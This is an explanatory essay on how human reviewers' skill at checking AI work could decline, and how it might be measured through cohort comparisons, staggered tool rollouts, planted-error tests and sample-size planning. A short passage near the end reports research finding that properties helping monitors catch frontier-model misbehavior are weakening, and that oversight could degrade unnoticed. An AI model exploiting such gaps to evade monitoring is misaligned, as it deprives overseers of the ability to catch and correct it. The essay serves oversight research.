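Deskilling and failure to form skill should leave different patterns across ages. Suppose AI arrives in a profession in 2025. People in it finish training at about 25, and until then reviewers of every age averaged 70. In one version of the future, trainees still learn without AI, but using it at work then costs every reviewer 6 points. In the other, working reviewers lose nothing, but people who train with AI only ever reach 60:

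| Age | 2022 | 2032, deskilling | 2042, deskilling | 2032, failure to form skill | 2042, failure to form skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 64 | 64 | 60 | 60 |
| 40 | 70 | 64 | 64 | 70 | 60 |
| 50 | 70 | 64 | 64 | 70 | 70 |

Suppose a profession has three equally large age groups, and reviewers in all of them scored 70 in 2022. With deskilling, scores fall at all ages together and then level off, so someone who was 30 in 2022 scores 64 at 40. With failure to form skill, that person still scores 70 in 2032, but the youngest group scores 60, and the low scores move up one age group each decade. The average is then 66.7 in 2032, higher than the 64 under deskilling, but it falls to 63.3 by 2042 and 60 by 2052. A profession could therefore lose its ability to train good reviewers and see only a mild fall in its average score for the first ten years.

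If AI prevents people from learning, each new cohort should do badly until the training changes, whereas the pandemic should affect only certain birth years.

Deskilling could look like a cohort effect if young reviewers use AI most and so lose the most skill. Testing newcomers without AI when they finish training, and again some years later, would help separate what they never learned from what they lost. But people normally keep improving in their first years of work, so a newcomer who scores 60 at age 25 and again at 30 may have missed five years of learning without losing any skill.

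### Word problems and graphs

Researchers can avoid much of the difficulty of separating age, period and cohort effects by comparing two kinds of task that the same people do at the same time. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian and colleagues used records from ALEKS, an American mathematics platform with more than four million students a year. Some of its exercises are word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot and solve in seconds. Others require the student to read a graph and move parts of it on the screen, which is much harder to hand over to a chatbot. Phones, the pandemic or a weaker group of students should affect both kinds of exercise, but chatbots should mainly affect the word problems.

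The researchers analysed 3.2 million learning interactions from 2015 to 2025, from fifth grade (about age ten) to college. In simplified form, their equation is

log of study time = topic + quarter + β × (word problem × quarters since ChatGPT) + error

The "topic" term accounts for some exercises always taking longer than others. The "quarter" term accounts for anything that changes study time on both kinds of exercise in a given three months. "Word problem" is 1 for word problems and 0 for graph problems, so β is how much more time changed on word problems than on graph problems in each quarter after ChatGPT came out.

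For college students, β was −0.0284, which means that time spent on word problems fell by about 2.8% a quarter relative to time spent on graph problems. Over 11 quarters, this compounds to a fall of about 27% (1 − e^(−0.0284 × 11)). If times on graph problems hadn't changed, a word problem that used to take ten minutes would now take a little over seven.

| Students | Change in study time on word problems after 11 quarters | 95% interval |
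|---|---|---|
| Fifth grade | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| College | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

The age pattern fits AI use, since ten-year-olds do less of their work alone with a chatbot available than older students do. The timing also fits. Before ChatGPT, high school and college students were getting slightly slower on word problems compared with graph problems. When the researchers adjusted for that trend, the estimated falls grew to 37.0% and 35.8%.

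But students might have become more efficient at word problems. To check, Rismanchian and colleagues used a separate set of 12.2 million answer times from a placement test that more than 400 colleges use to decide which mathematics course a student can start with. Some students take the test under supervision and others don't. Without supervision, the time students spent on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems. Under supervision it hardly changed, and the data rule out a change of more than about 3% in either direction. Students who had become more efficient would have been faster in both settings.

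### Did they learn less?

Studying faster does no harm if students learn just as much. To test whether they did, Rismanchian and colleagues looked at which questions students got right on the placement test. Many students first take the test unsupervised, practise on the platform and then take it again. The researchers used the second attempt. The software chooses most questions based on how well a student is doing, which would distort the comparison, so the researchers used only the questions chosen at random, about one in 30.

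In 6,698 supervised answers to 66 questions, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% over 11 quarters compared with graph problems. In the 3,223 unsupervised answers, the odds rose by 85%. If students used to get 70% of the word problems right, they would now get about 64% right under supervision and 81% without it. A programme that relied on unsupervised tests would have reported a marked improvement while students who couldn't use AI were doing worse.

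The supervised result is much less certain than the results on study time. After 11 quarters, the odds of a correct answer could be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.98 times what they were. Accuracy that started at 70% would then be between 57% and just under 70%. The usual conversion gives a fall of about 0.16 standard deviations, with a range from 0.01 to 0.32. The best estimate is about as large as the fall in PISA reading scores between 2022 and 2025, but the true effect could be too small to matter.

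The result was also borderline in other checks. The researchers shuffled the labels "word problem" and "graph problem" among the questions 1,000 times, and 5.6% of the shuffles produced an effect at least as large as the real one. When they shuffled only among questions of similar difficulty, 2.7% did. If the model uses a single drop after ChatGPT instead of a gradual decline, the estimated fall in the odds is 18%, which could be due to chance. The supervised answers go back only to mid-2020, so schooling was disrupted during most of the pre-ChatGPT period they cover. Leaving out the quarters up to mid-2021 hardly changed the estimate, but it left only about six quarters before ChatGPT for comparison.

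Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI can explain why supervised scores fell while unsupervised scores rose. This doesn't quite follow, because the two changes could have different causes. AI use during the test is by far the most likely reason for the unsupervised rise. But weaker reading could explain the supervised fall, since students have to read a word problem carefully to solve it, and teenagers' reading was getting worse before chatbots arrived. Graph problems depend less on reading, so comparing them with word problems wouldn't remove this effect.

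AI remains the more likely explanation for at least part of the fall. Students started spending much less time on these exercises, and in the school experiment by Bastani and colleagues, access to a chatbot during practice lowered later exam scores. But nobody recorded which students on the platform used AI, and the study times come from different students than the test answers. A stronger study would follow the same students from practice to a supervised test. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

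The design could work for oversight skill. Suppose a company's AI tool reliably catches arithmetic slips in reports but can't tell whether the data came from a suitable source. Each year, the company could give reviewers a supervised test, without AI, that contains both kinds of error. If their detection of arithmetic slips fell from 60% to 50% while their detection of unsuitable sources fell from 60% to 58%, the extra loss for arithmetic slips would be 8 percentage points. Ageing, tiredness and less able recruits should affect detection of both kinds of error, so reliance on the tool would be a likely cause of the extra loss. The company would miss any damage that reliance did to checking in general. If people who use AI become less persistent, as the experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest, they may find fewer errors of both kinds.

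The comparison will also work only for a limited time. Rismanchian and colleagues point out that AI systems are getting better at reading images and operating a web browser, so students will be able to give them graph problems as well. Once they do, the two kinds of exercise will no longer differ in exposure to AI.

### Introducing a tool in stages

An organisation that is about to introduce an AI tool can set up a better comparison by deciding at random which teams get it first. Gan and Gan propose this for checking work, using what medical researchers call a stepped-wedge design. All the teams get the tool in the end, which makes the plan easier to accept than a trial in which half of them never do. With four groups of teams and a test every six months, it could look like this:

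| Group | Start | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No tool | Tool | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| B | No tool | No tool | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| C | No tool | No tool | No tool | Tool | Tool |
| D | No tool | No tool | No tool | No tool | Tool |

In every round, the testers switch the tool off and measure how well reviewers find planted errors. At 18 months, they can compare group A, which has had the tool for at least a year, with group D, which hasn't had it yet. Other changes during those 18 months, such as a new kind of report or a hiring freeze, should have affected both groups. The analysis has to allow for the date of each test, because later rounds include more teams with the tool. Gan and Gan also suggest keeping teams that work closely together in the same group, so that teams still waiting for the tool don't pick up new habits from teams already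 using it.

The test would have to be long. Gan and Gan calculate that with 100 faulty and 100 sound reports, the standard error of one reviewer's d′ is about 0.25, far too large to detect a small loss of skill. Averaging over many reviewers reduces the error. If 25 reviewers in each of groups A and D take such a test at the start and again at 18 months, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is about ±0.2, small enough to detect the fall from 1.645 to 1.3 in the earlier example. To detect a loss of 0.1 with a margin of ±0.05, each group would need about 400 people. These figures assume that reviewers otherwise change by similar amounts. Real groups would need to be larger, particularly because people in the same team tend to change together.

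At ten minutes a report, 200 reports would take each reviewer more than 30 hours. Dividing the reports among reviewers would reduce this burden but require more people. When false alarms are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from estimating how often they occur, so adding sound reports is a fairly easy way to make the test more precise. With 400 sound reports and 100 faulty ones, the standard error drops from 0.25 to 0.16.

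A staggered rollout can show that the tool caused a loss of unaided performance, but not why. Gan and Gan would therefore record how much reviewers rely on the tool and how much checking they still do themselves. They would also give extra training to some reviewers, chosen at random. If the tool lowers scores only among reviewers without the training, lack of practice is the likely reason, and the training is a remedy. If scores don't fall even though reviewers practise much less, the skill may not fade as quickly as the theory assumes.

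A planned test is much more reliable than waiting for the tool to break down. A software update that disables an automated checker may also make the work harder, and reviewers would then do worse even if they had lost no skill.

The main weakness of a staggered rollout is that it ends too soon. In the example, group D gets the tool after 18 months, which leaves nobody without it. That may be long enough to detect deskilling in people who check reports every day, but failure to form skill could take five or ten years to show. Few managers would keep a useful tool from a quarter of their staff for that long. People waiting for the tool may also use a chatbot on their own, as many programmers did in the pilots by Shen and Tamkin despite being asked not to.

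### When everyone uses AI

If every group uses AI, researchers can still compare heavy users with light users. Suppose AI does 20% of the checking for light users and 80% for heavy users, and over five years light users' unaided scores fall by 0.1 SD and heavy users' by 0.4 SD. Each extra 10 percentage points of AI use then goes with an extra loss of 0.05 SD, and researchers would expect no loss in a person who didn't use AI.

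This calculation assumes that heavy and light users would otherwise have changed in the same way. They probably wouldn't have, because people choose how much to use AI, and those who were already losing interest in checking may have been the first to hand it to AI. The comparison is more convincing when reviewers don't choose how much AI they use. At the Japanese colonoscopy centre, for example, only half of the examination rooms had AI. Offices of the same company may also get a tool at different times because of licences or local rules. Those dates probably have little to do with how well each office's reviewers can check a report, even though they aren't random.

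Comparisons between people who use AI more and people who use it less get weaker as AI spreads, because the precision of the estimate depends on how much AI use varies between people. If the standard deviation of AI use shrinks from 30 percentage points to 5, researchers need 36 times as many people ((30 ÷ 5)²) to measure the same effect with the same precision. The few who still avoid AI also become less typical, as METR found when developers refused to work without it.

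AI can also affect people who don't use it. If universities stop teaching students to check statistics because AI does it, students who never use a chatbot will miss those lessons too. A comparison of users with non-users would then find no difference, even though AI had made both groups worse at checking statistics. The mathematics study would also miss any harm that AI does to performance on word problems and graph problems alike, because its "quarter" term absorbs that shared harm. Such comparisons can therefore underestimate AI's effect, and only a long-run trend on a stable test would show the part that everyone shares.

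Researchers can run experiments even after everyone has adopted AI, by staggering the introduction of the next tool or by giving a random half of reviewers regular practice without AI. Neither would fully replace a test from before AI arrived. If practice raised reviewers' scores by 0.2 SD, AI might have previously lowered them by that much, or the same practice might have helped just as much in 2015, before reviewers used AI. Professions that have barely begun to use AI can avoid this uncertainty by testing their reviewers before its use spreads.

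## Which indicators would show a decline early enough to act?

A profession that tests its reviewers before AI spreads will have a baseline, but it must still choose what to monitor afterwards. A loss of skill would probably appear in stages. People would first do less checking themselves, then do worse on tests without AI. The errors they missed would lead to recalls, lawsuits or harmed patients only later. Organisations that wait for this harm will respond too late, because retraining takes months or years. But they will often be wrong if they treat every drop in practice as a loss of skill, because people can practise less and stay good.

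The indicators below are listed in the order they are likely to change. Most exist in some form, usually for another purpose. The most important one, a regular unaided test on seeded errors (known mistakes planted in verified work), is still a proposal.

| Indicator | Status | Source of the figures | What it would miss | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of unaided checking | Exists for reactor operators, as shifts worked; a proposal for people who check AI | Work records and AI usage logs | Whether anyone learned from those hours | Switch off the official tool and use a private chatbot |
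| Review time per change or report | Many companies have the raw logs; using them to track oversight is a proposal | Code and document systems | Attention, since an open file may go unread | Leave the file open before approving it |
| Workload per senior reviewer | Exists at some research conferences | Published counts of submissions and staff | How hard each case is | Add names to the list of reviewers |
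| Entry-level hiring and training places | Exists | Employment statistics and professional bodies | What the recruits learn | Relabel other jobs as entry-level |
| Unaided d′ on seeded errors, by profession and cohort | Proposal | A supervised yearly test | Kinds of error nobody thought to plant | Coach people for the test, or keep weak reviewers away |
| Detection of errors planted in daily work | Exists in airport screening; a proposal for people who check AI | The system that delivers the work | Unaided skill, if the AI is on | Warn staff, or plant easy errors |
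| Errors found late | Exists in many fields | Recalls, retractions and corrected accounts | Errors nobody ever finds | Stop looking, or call the error something else |
| Performance when tools go down | Outage logs exist; scoring people's checking during outages is a proposal | Incident records and drills | Tools that fail without anyone noticing | Hold work back until the tool returns |

### Counting practice

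American nuclear power has one of the most complete systems for maintaining rarely used skills. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart F—Licenses*, a power reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep active status. That is 56 to 60 hours, about a tenth of a full-time job. Operators who fall short must work 40 hours under supervision, including a complete tour of the plant, before resuming their duties. All operators take an operating test every year and a written exam in each training cycle, which lasts up to two years.

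Hours in the control room are not enough, because an operator can spend an uneventful quarter watching automatic controls, as Bainbridge warned. The regulations therefore list events that operators must practise handling, on a simulator if necessary. Operators practise for coolant leaks and loss of electrical power every year, and for a faulty automatic control system and a failed nuclear instrument at least every two years. The last two are the nearest equivalents to a faulty AI checker.

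Gan and Gan suggest that organisations copy three parts of this system for people who check AI work: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the share of errors that reviewers must be able to catch, because a fixed number of hours may be too little for one task and more than enough for another. For example, catching 90% of errors while flagging 5% of sound work requires a d′ of 2.93, and the reviewers in their simulation had a d′ of 1.645 without the tool. An organisation with that target would have to test people first, then find out how much practice keeps them at the required level.

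The nuclear system is less useful for measuring trends. Its tests check whether each operator is competent now, and plants can write and run the tests themselves. Plants are required to keep the exams and each operator's answers only until the operator renews their six-year licence. Comparing the operators of 2026 with those of 2046 would mean keeping those records much longer.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* sets a simpler rule for airline pilots, who must have made three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days, in the same type of aircraft or an approved simulator. Those who haven't must make three more under a check pilot's supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. But the rule sets no minimum for how much of each flight a pilot must fly by hand.

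In the 2010s, it was hard to find out whether airline pilots were keeping up their manual skills. In January 2013, the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to give pilots more chances to fly manually. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), by the U.S. Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, reported that the FAA did not know whether airlines had done so. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but had no industry-wide data to confirm it.

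The auditors visited nine airlines and found only two that analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two of the nine discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of these allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, and its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in those environments.

Asking pilots how often they fly by hand would not have filled the gap. The auditors cite a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. The pilots' average scores for different manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale where the FAA's standard was 4. Either the pilots practised less than they said or the practice wasn't enough, and both are reasons to combine records of practice with a test.

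The FAA agreed to write guidance on how pilots should monitor automation but rejected the auditors' proposal to develop metrics for that monitoring. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends practices for both manual flying and monitoring.

Organisations that use AI could avoid the FAA's problem fairly easily, because their software can record whether a reviewer had the AI tool open. The record should separate checking work from producing it, since a programmer who writes code by hand but lets AI review it is practising writing code, not checking it.

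Review time is easy to collect but hard to interpret. If the average review of a 20-page report drops from 30 minutes to 10, reviewers may be skimming, or a tool may be doing the arithmetic for them. A better measure is the share of reviews that are too fast for the reviewer to have read the report. Nobody can read 20 pages in two minutes, so if reviewers approve a fifth of these reports that quickly, a manager has reason to investigate, whatever the average is.

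Workload should be counted separately for each role, because growth in the number of people in one role can hide a rising load in another. Gan and Gan give the example of ICLR, a large AI research conference, where submissions rose by 60% between 2024 and 2025. The number of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help make the decisions, grew by only 32%. Submissions per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1.

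Entry-level hiring gives the longest warning. In a profession of 1,000 people who each work for 40 years, 25 are hired each year and about 875 have more than five years' experience. If hiring halves, the number of experienced people won't change for five years, but it will be down 7% after ten years and 21% after twenty. Replacing the lost experience would then take many years, whereas the hiring figures would have shown the change in the first year. A recession can also halve hiring, and a smaller intake may get better training, so a fall in hiring is a reason to test newcomers but isn't evidence that they are less able.

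### Planting errors in daily work

Airports already test their security staff with planted cases during ordinary shifts. In a system called threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, then shows the screener a message that it was a test. Managers can see how often each screener finds the planted threats, and can estimate false alarms because nearly all the other bags are harmless.

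Scientific journals have tried something similar, but only in occasional experiments. The *BMJ*, a medical journal, sent reviewers papers with deliberate errors, and a typical reviewer missed most of the major ones. To show a trend, the journal would have to repeat the experiment for years with comparable papers.

A company that checks AI-written reports could run a programme like the airports' at low cost. Suppose 100 reviewers each check 1,000 reports a year and the company plants an error in 1% of them, or 1,000 reports in total. If reviewers catch about half the errors, the margin of error on that rate is around 3 percentage points, or somewhat more because reviewers differ in skill.

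But reviewers normally work with their AI tools on, so the result would measure assisted performance. To measure unaided skill, the company could switch the tool off for a random tenth of the planted cases, and for some sound ones so that its absence didn't reveal which cases contained errors. That would leave only about 100 planted cases reviewed unaided each year, with a margin of error of 10 points, so a longer test is still necessary.

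Surprise is the main advantage of planted cases. The 2016 audit cites a NASA study that gave pilots emergencies both in the predictable form common in airline training and in less predictable conditions. It found that what pilots learn in training may not carry over well to real flights. When pilots know a test is coming, they can also avoid using the skill it is meant to measure. A pilot who grades others for the FAA told the auditors that most of them "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during evaluations, to reduce the risk of a mistake. A test of unaided checking therefore has to prevent people from switching the AI back on.

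### Signs that come late

Gaube and colleagues judge the effectiveness of oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. This is the right goal, but harm is a poor early indicator, because good tools can hide a loss of skill. The excellent checker from Gan and Gan's simulation, set beside a weaker one, gives an idea of how late the signs can come:

| Automated checker | Errors caught with the checker | Errors caught when it first fails | After five periods without it | After ten periods |
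|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

In a model where organisations deliberately cut back on practice as their tools get better, moving from the worse checker to the better one reduces missed errors from 13.2% to 0.7%, and every outcome the organisation tracks improves. These modelled figures don't predict what any real company would experience.

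The last columns also show that most of the damage from an outage comes early, because the simulated organisation starts to retrain its reviewers as soon as the checker fails. If a long outage is used as a test, an average over its full length would make the reviewers look much better prepared than they were. Records of real outages should therefore separate the first hours or days from the rest.

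Counts of errors found late can also rise because AI has become better at finding old mistakes. If a company runs a new model over five years of approved reports and finds 300 errors, its count goes up even if its reviewers are no worse than before. To correct for this, the company could have experts recheck a random sample of approved work every year, with the same method and effort each time. It would still have to allow for changes in how many errors the work contained before review.

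The automated checker needs its own yearly test on current work, because it can fail without any visible outage.

### What European law requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the EU's AI Act requires developers to supply high-risk AI systems in a form that lets overseers understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26, as Gan and Gan summarise it, requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Act does not set out how overseers should maintain that competence when AI does the routine work, or how anyone should check that they would still have it when the AI fails.

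These duties don't apply yet either, because lawmakers postponed their August 2026 start. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The stand-alone systems include those used in employment, education and migration, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

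The same amendments weakened employers' duty to ensure that staff who work with AI have enough "AI literacy". Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), employers only have to support its development and need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". According to the preamble, the old duty didn't suit every kind of organisation and was a burden on smaller companies in particular. That is reasonable for a small firm that uses a chatbot for its letters, but less convincing for a company whose staff must catch errors in a high-risk system.

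The amendments also let the European Commission limit Article 14 for AI in some products, if other product law protects people at least as well. This power does not extend to Article 26.

The European technical standards still in preparation for high-risk AI could recommend that organisations regularly test overseers working without AI and keep the results. The standards bodies missed two deadlines, and by October 2026 only one standard had appeared, on quality management.

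### How many people to test

Suppose a testing programme wants to detect a fall of 0.1 SD between two rounds. It wants an 80% chance of finding a real fall of that size, and only a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none. The number of people it needs in each round is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,570

To detect a change of 0.1 SD, the total standard error of the measured change can be no more than 0.1 ÷ 2.8, or about 0.036 SD. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the 5% limit on false positives, and 0.84, which comes from the 80% chance of detecting a real change.

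With 1,570 people in each round, chance differences between the two samples use up all of that allowance. Link error, the uncertainty from connecting two rounds through a limited set of repeated questions, adds to them. A link error of 0.04 SD would exceed the allowance by itself. The programme would then have a 46% chance of detecting the fall with 1,570 people per round, and testing everyone in the country would raise that only to about 71%.

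| Fall to detect | Link error | People needed in each round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 SD | None | 1,570 |
| 0.1 SD | 0.02 SD | 2,290 |
| 0.1 SD | 0.04 SD | No number is enough |
| 0.2 SD | 0.02 SD | 430 |
| 0.2 SD | 0.04 SD | 570 |

If the difficulty of a typical question drifts by 0.3 SD, as in the earlier example, about 56 repeated questions would give a link error of 0.04 SD. Cutting the error to 0.02 SD would take about 225. No reviewer could get through that many questions in a day, but the programme could give each reviewer a different selection, as long as every question went to enough people.

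Estimates are much less precise for one person. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases gives an individual's d′ a standard error of about 0.25. The change between two such tests has a margin of error of about ±0.7, twice the fall from 1.645 to 1.3 in the earlier example. A profession could therefore learn that its reviewers are getting worse long before it could identify which ones. This is a good reason to promise people that their scores won't affect their jobs, which would also make them less likely to refuse the test or cheat.

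### A minimal yearly panel

A small programme could start with three professions whose members check a lot of AI work, such as programmers, radiologists and financial auditors. In each, it would test 450 people who qualified before 2023 and 450 who have just finished training. The newcomers would be different people every year. Half of the experienced group would return the following year, so testers could see how individuals change and how much scores rise just from having taken the test before.

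Specialists who oversee frontier AI systems should take a version of the test too, but there may be too few of them for a precise result. With 100 people in each round, the programme could reliably detect only a fall of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

Each participant would spend one supervised day working through 40 ten-minute cases without AI. About ten of the cases would contain a planted error, but the number would vary by person. The 40 cases would come from a pool of about 225 repeated cases for each profession. Five extra cases with the latest kinds of AI error would get a separate score. A body independent of the employers would keep the cases secret and choose who takes the test.

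Testing all six groups would take 2,700 days a year, roughly the working time of 12 full-time employees. Writing and verifying the cases would take more time, especially in the first year. Employers would also report hours of unaided checking, the share of approvals made implausibly fast, and entry-level hiring.

The programme would test a group more closely if its members practised less. For example, it might double the group's sample if typical hours of unaided checking fell by a third within two years. That threshold is a guess, and the programme should replace it once it has enough data to see how hours relate to d′.

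A warning about declining skill would need stronger evidence. A group's unaided d′ would have to fall from its first-round level by more than the margin of error, which is about 0.14 SD with 450 people in each round and a link error of 0.02 SD. The fall would also have to appear again the next year, and remain after testers had removed cases that had drifted and adjusted for changes in who took the test.

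The repeat matters because the programme tests six groups. If no group's skill had changed, there would still be about a 14% chance each year that at least one appeared to have fallen. Requiring the same result two years running reduces that to about 3%, but it delays the warning by a year and misses more of the real declines. A lasting fall of 0.2 SD in one group's skill would trigger the warning after two rounds about 70% of the time. Employers could therefore respond to the first fall with a small change, such as a few more hours of unaided checking a month, and leave larger changes to training until the second.

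For reviewers who start with a d′ of 1.645, a fall of 0.2 SD might lower their d′ by about 0.15. This assumes that true d′ has an SD of 0.5 across reviewers, and that random measurement error in a one-day test raises the SD of their scores to about 0.75. At the same rate of false alarms, they would then catch 44% of errors instead of 50%.

An employer that needs a minimum level of detection should act before its reviewers fall to that level. If the minimum d′ is 1.645, reviewers are losing 0.1 a year, and retraining takes a year to work, the employer has to begin retraining when their d′ is still about 1.75.

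## How fast could oversight skill change over the next ten to twenty years?

Reviewers who rely on AI might lose 0.1 of d′ a year, 0.01, or nothing, because there is no long record of oversight skill from which to project a trend. A forecast has to start instead from the factors that could change it: how fast skill fades when people practise less, how newcomers compare with the people they replace, how many people use AI heavily, and how much harder AI's mistakes become to find. Most of these values have to be assumed, so the results show how the factors interact but don't predict what will happen.

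### When practice halves

In the simplest model, some skill fades each year and practice adds some back:

skill next year = q × skill this year + new practice

The survival rate, q, is the share of a skill that remains after a year without practice or training. If q is 0.9, a reviewer whose skill is steady at 100 units loses 10 units a year and regains 10 through practice. Suppose an AI tool then takes over half of her checking, so that practice adds only 5 units a year. Her skill drops to 95 after one year and 90.5 after two. It keeps falling, more and more slowly, towards 50, where she would lose 5 units a year and regain 5 through practice.

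We can turn this into detection rates using the reviewers from the earlier example, who catch 50% of errors without their tool while flagging 5% of sound work. Gan and Gan measure skill by the square of d′, which is 2.71 for these reviewers. People without special training would have 0.25, and the other 2.46 comes from expertise. If only the expertise fades, 67% of it, or 1.66, remains after ten years, making d′ √(1.66 + 0.25), or 1.38.

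| Years since practice halved | Expertise left | d′ | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.65 | 50% |
| 5 | 80% | 1.49 | 44% |
| 10 | 67% | 1.38 | 40% |
| 20 | 56% | 1.28 | 36% |
| Eventually | 50% | 1.22 | 33% |

The survival rate, q, affects only how fast the catch rate falls. If q were 0.8, these reviewers would catch 39% after five years. If it were 0.98, they would still catch 47% after ten years and 45% after twenty. In all three cases they end up at 33%, because half as much practice maintains only half as much expertise.

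Nobody has measured q for checking AI work. Gan and Gan cite a 1998 review which found that unused skills fade faster when they are mental or depend on accuracy than when they are physical, so checking skill may fade relatively fast. An employer could estimate q by testing reviewers before and after a year's leave. If q is 0.9, a year away would lower their squared d′ by about 0.25. A 200-case test has a standard error of 0.8 for one person, so the employer would need about 100 such reviewers to be fairly sure of any loss.

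Whether practice will halve is just as uncertain. A programmer who no longer writes code may spend more time reading it, and so get more practice at checking. How much she learns depends on whether she actually checks the code and whether she finds out what she missed. If she approves code because a second AI system has already reviewed it, she will learn very little, even from a thousand approvals a year.

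### When newcomers replace veterans

A profession's average skill can also fall without anyone losing skill. If 2.5% of its members retire each year, which fits 40-year careers, and their replacements, who trained with AI, are 0.5 SD less skilled, the average drops by 0.025 × 0.5 = 0.0125 SD a year. That comes to 0.125 SD in ten years and 0.25 SD in twenty.

Whole populations have changed faster than this. American IQ scores rose by about 0.2 SD a decade for most of the twentieth century, and reading scores in OECD countries fell by 0.28 SD between 2015 and 2025. But a gap of 0.5 SD between generations would be large, because the typical newcomer would be less skilled than 69% of the people trained before AI. Even with that gap, the profession's average would take eight years to fall by 0.1 SD.

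Comparing newcomers with earlier newcomers would reveal the gap much sooner. About 65 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it, provided the earlier group took the same test at the same stage of their careers.

Loss of practice could lower skill faster than replacement does. If true d′ has an SD of 0.5 across reviewers, as assumed earlier, the fall from 1.65 to 1.38 in the table is about 0.53 SD in ten years. That is four times the effect of replacement and nearly twice the ten-year fall in PISA reading scores. A fall that large would be very unusual for a whole country, but it is easier to imagine in a single profession, where a new tool can change most people's daily work within a few years.

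### The effect on the most skilled

A small fall in average skill greatly reduces the number of highly skilled people, from whom AI companies and safety institutes recruit their overseers. If everyone's skill falls by 0.2 SD in a profession of 100,000, the number of people more than 2 SD above the old average drops by 39%, from about 2,275 to 1,390. The number above the old average drops by only 16%, from 50,000 to about 42,000.

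This calculation assumes that the whole curve moves without changing shape. If the average fell by 0.2 SD but the spread of skill grew by 10%, the share above the old cut-off would stay at 2.3%. If the spread shrank by 10%, the share would fall to 0.7%. In PISA science, for example, the average fell but the share of top performers didn't. So a forecast about specialists needs an assumption about the spread as well as the average, and a testing programme should report both.

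### How many people use AI heavily

Few people yet use AI enough to have halved their practice. As of August 2026, 16% of American employees used AI at work daily, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, Gallup's summary of its surveys. Daily use was 44% in technology, 29% in finance, 24% in professional services and between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries.

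For many of these people, AI does only part of the work. In a Gallup survey earlier in 2026, 51% of those who used AI at work used it for writing and editing and 49% for search or research, but only 16% used it for help with coding and 16% for automation. The National CIO Review's *Workplace AI Growth Continues Despite Limited System Change* reports a survey by Epoch AI and Ipsos in which 27% of people who used AI for work said it had replaced some of their tasks. Another 21% said they had taken on new tasks because of it.

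*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) found that frequent AI users reported spending less time on searching and writing, while most noticed no change in mental effort. This is mildly reassuring, since people who think as hard as before are probably still practising something. But people have misjudged much simpler things about their own AI use, such as whether it made them faster.

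If practice halves for reviewers who use AI daily and stays the same for everyone else, the average detection rate after ten years is 48% when 16% of reviewers are daily users, 45% when 44% are, as in the technology industry, and 40% when all are. The average in the wider workforce could therefore look healthy while daily users lost a good deal of skill.

AI use is still growing, though not explosively. Gallup found that 16% of American employees used AI daily in August, up from 15% in its previous quarterly survey. If the share kept rising by a point a quarter, it would reach half by early 2035. Margondai and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which the share of workers who did at least some of their work with AI rose from 16% to 21% in the year to late 2025. Neither series measures how much of each task people hand over. A programmer who used to ask AI for single functions every day and now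 delegates whole features to an agent would count as a daily user both before and after the change.

### Harder mistakes

AI's work may also become harder to check while people's skill changes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties of frontier models that help monitors catch misbehavior. In AISI's pre-release tests, many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

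In May 2026, AISI concluded from a review of research and 25 expert interviews that existing oversight methods largely worked well on the systems of the time. It also identified more than twenty ways in which these methods could get worse, and warned that some of the loss might go unnoticed because nobody routinely tracks many of the properties they depend on.

These findings are about how well monitors, many of them AI systems, can follow an AI agent. They don't give a rate at which errors in a legal contract or a trial report become harder for a person to see. Suppose, for scale, that d′ falls 3% a year for reviewers whose skill stays the same. They would go from catching 50% of errors to 33% in ten years. Halving their practice would eventually cause an equally large drop if the errors didn't get harder to see. If errors got harder and practice was halved, reviewers would catch about 27%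 after ten years.

Better tools might make up for much of this. But if the assumed 3% is roughly right, how hard the errors are to catch could matter more than any plausible change in people's skill.

### Will employers keep people in practice?

Employers partly decide how much practice reviewers get, and good tools give them a reason to cut it. In Gan and Gan's simulation, each organisation chooses how much routine checking to leave to people as practice and how much training to pay for, aiming to minimise the total cost of practice, training and missed errors.

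| Automated checker | Routine work kept as practice | Expertise (squared d′) | Errors caught when it first fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 5.12 | 75.0% |
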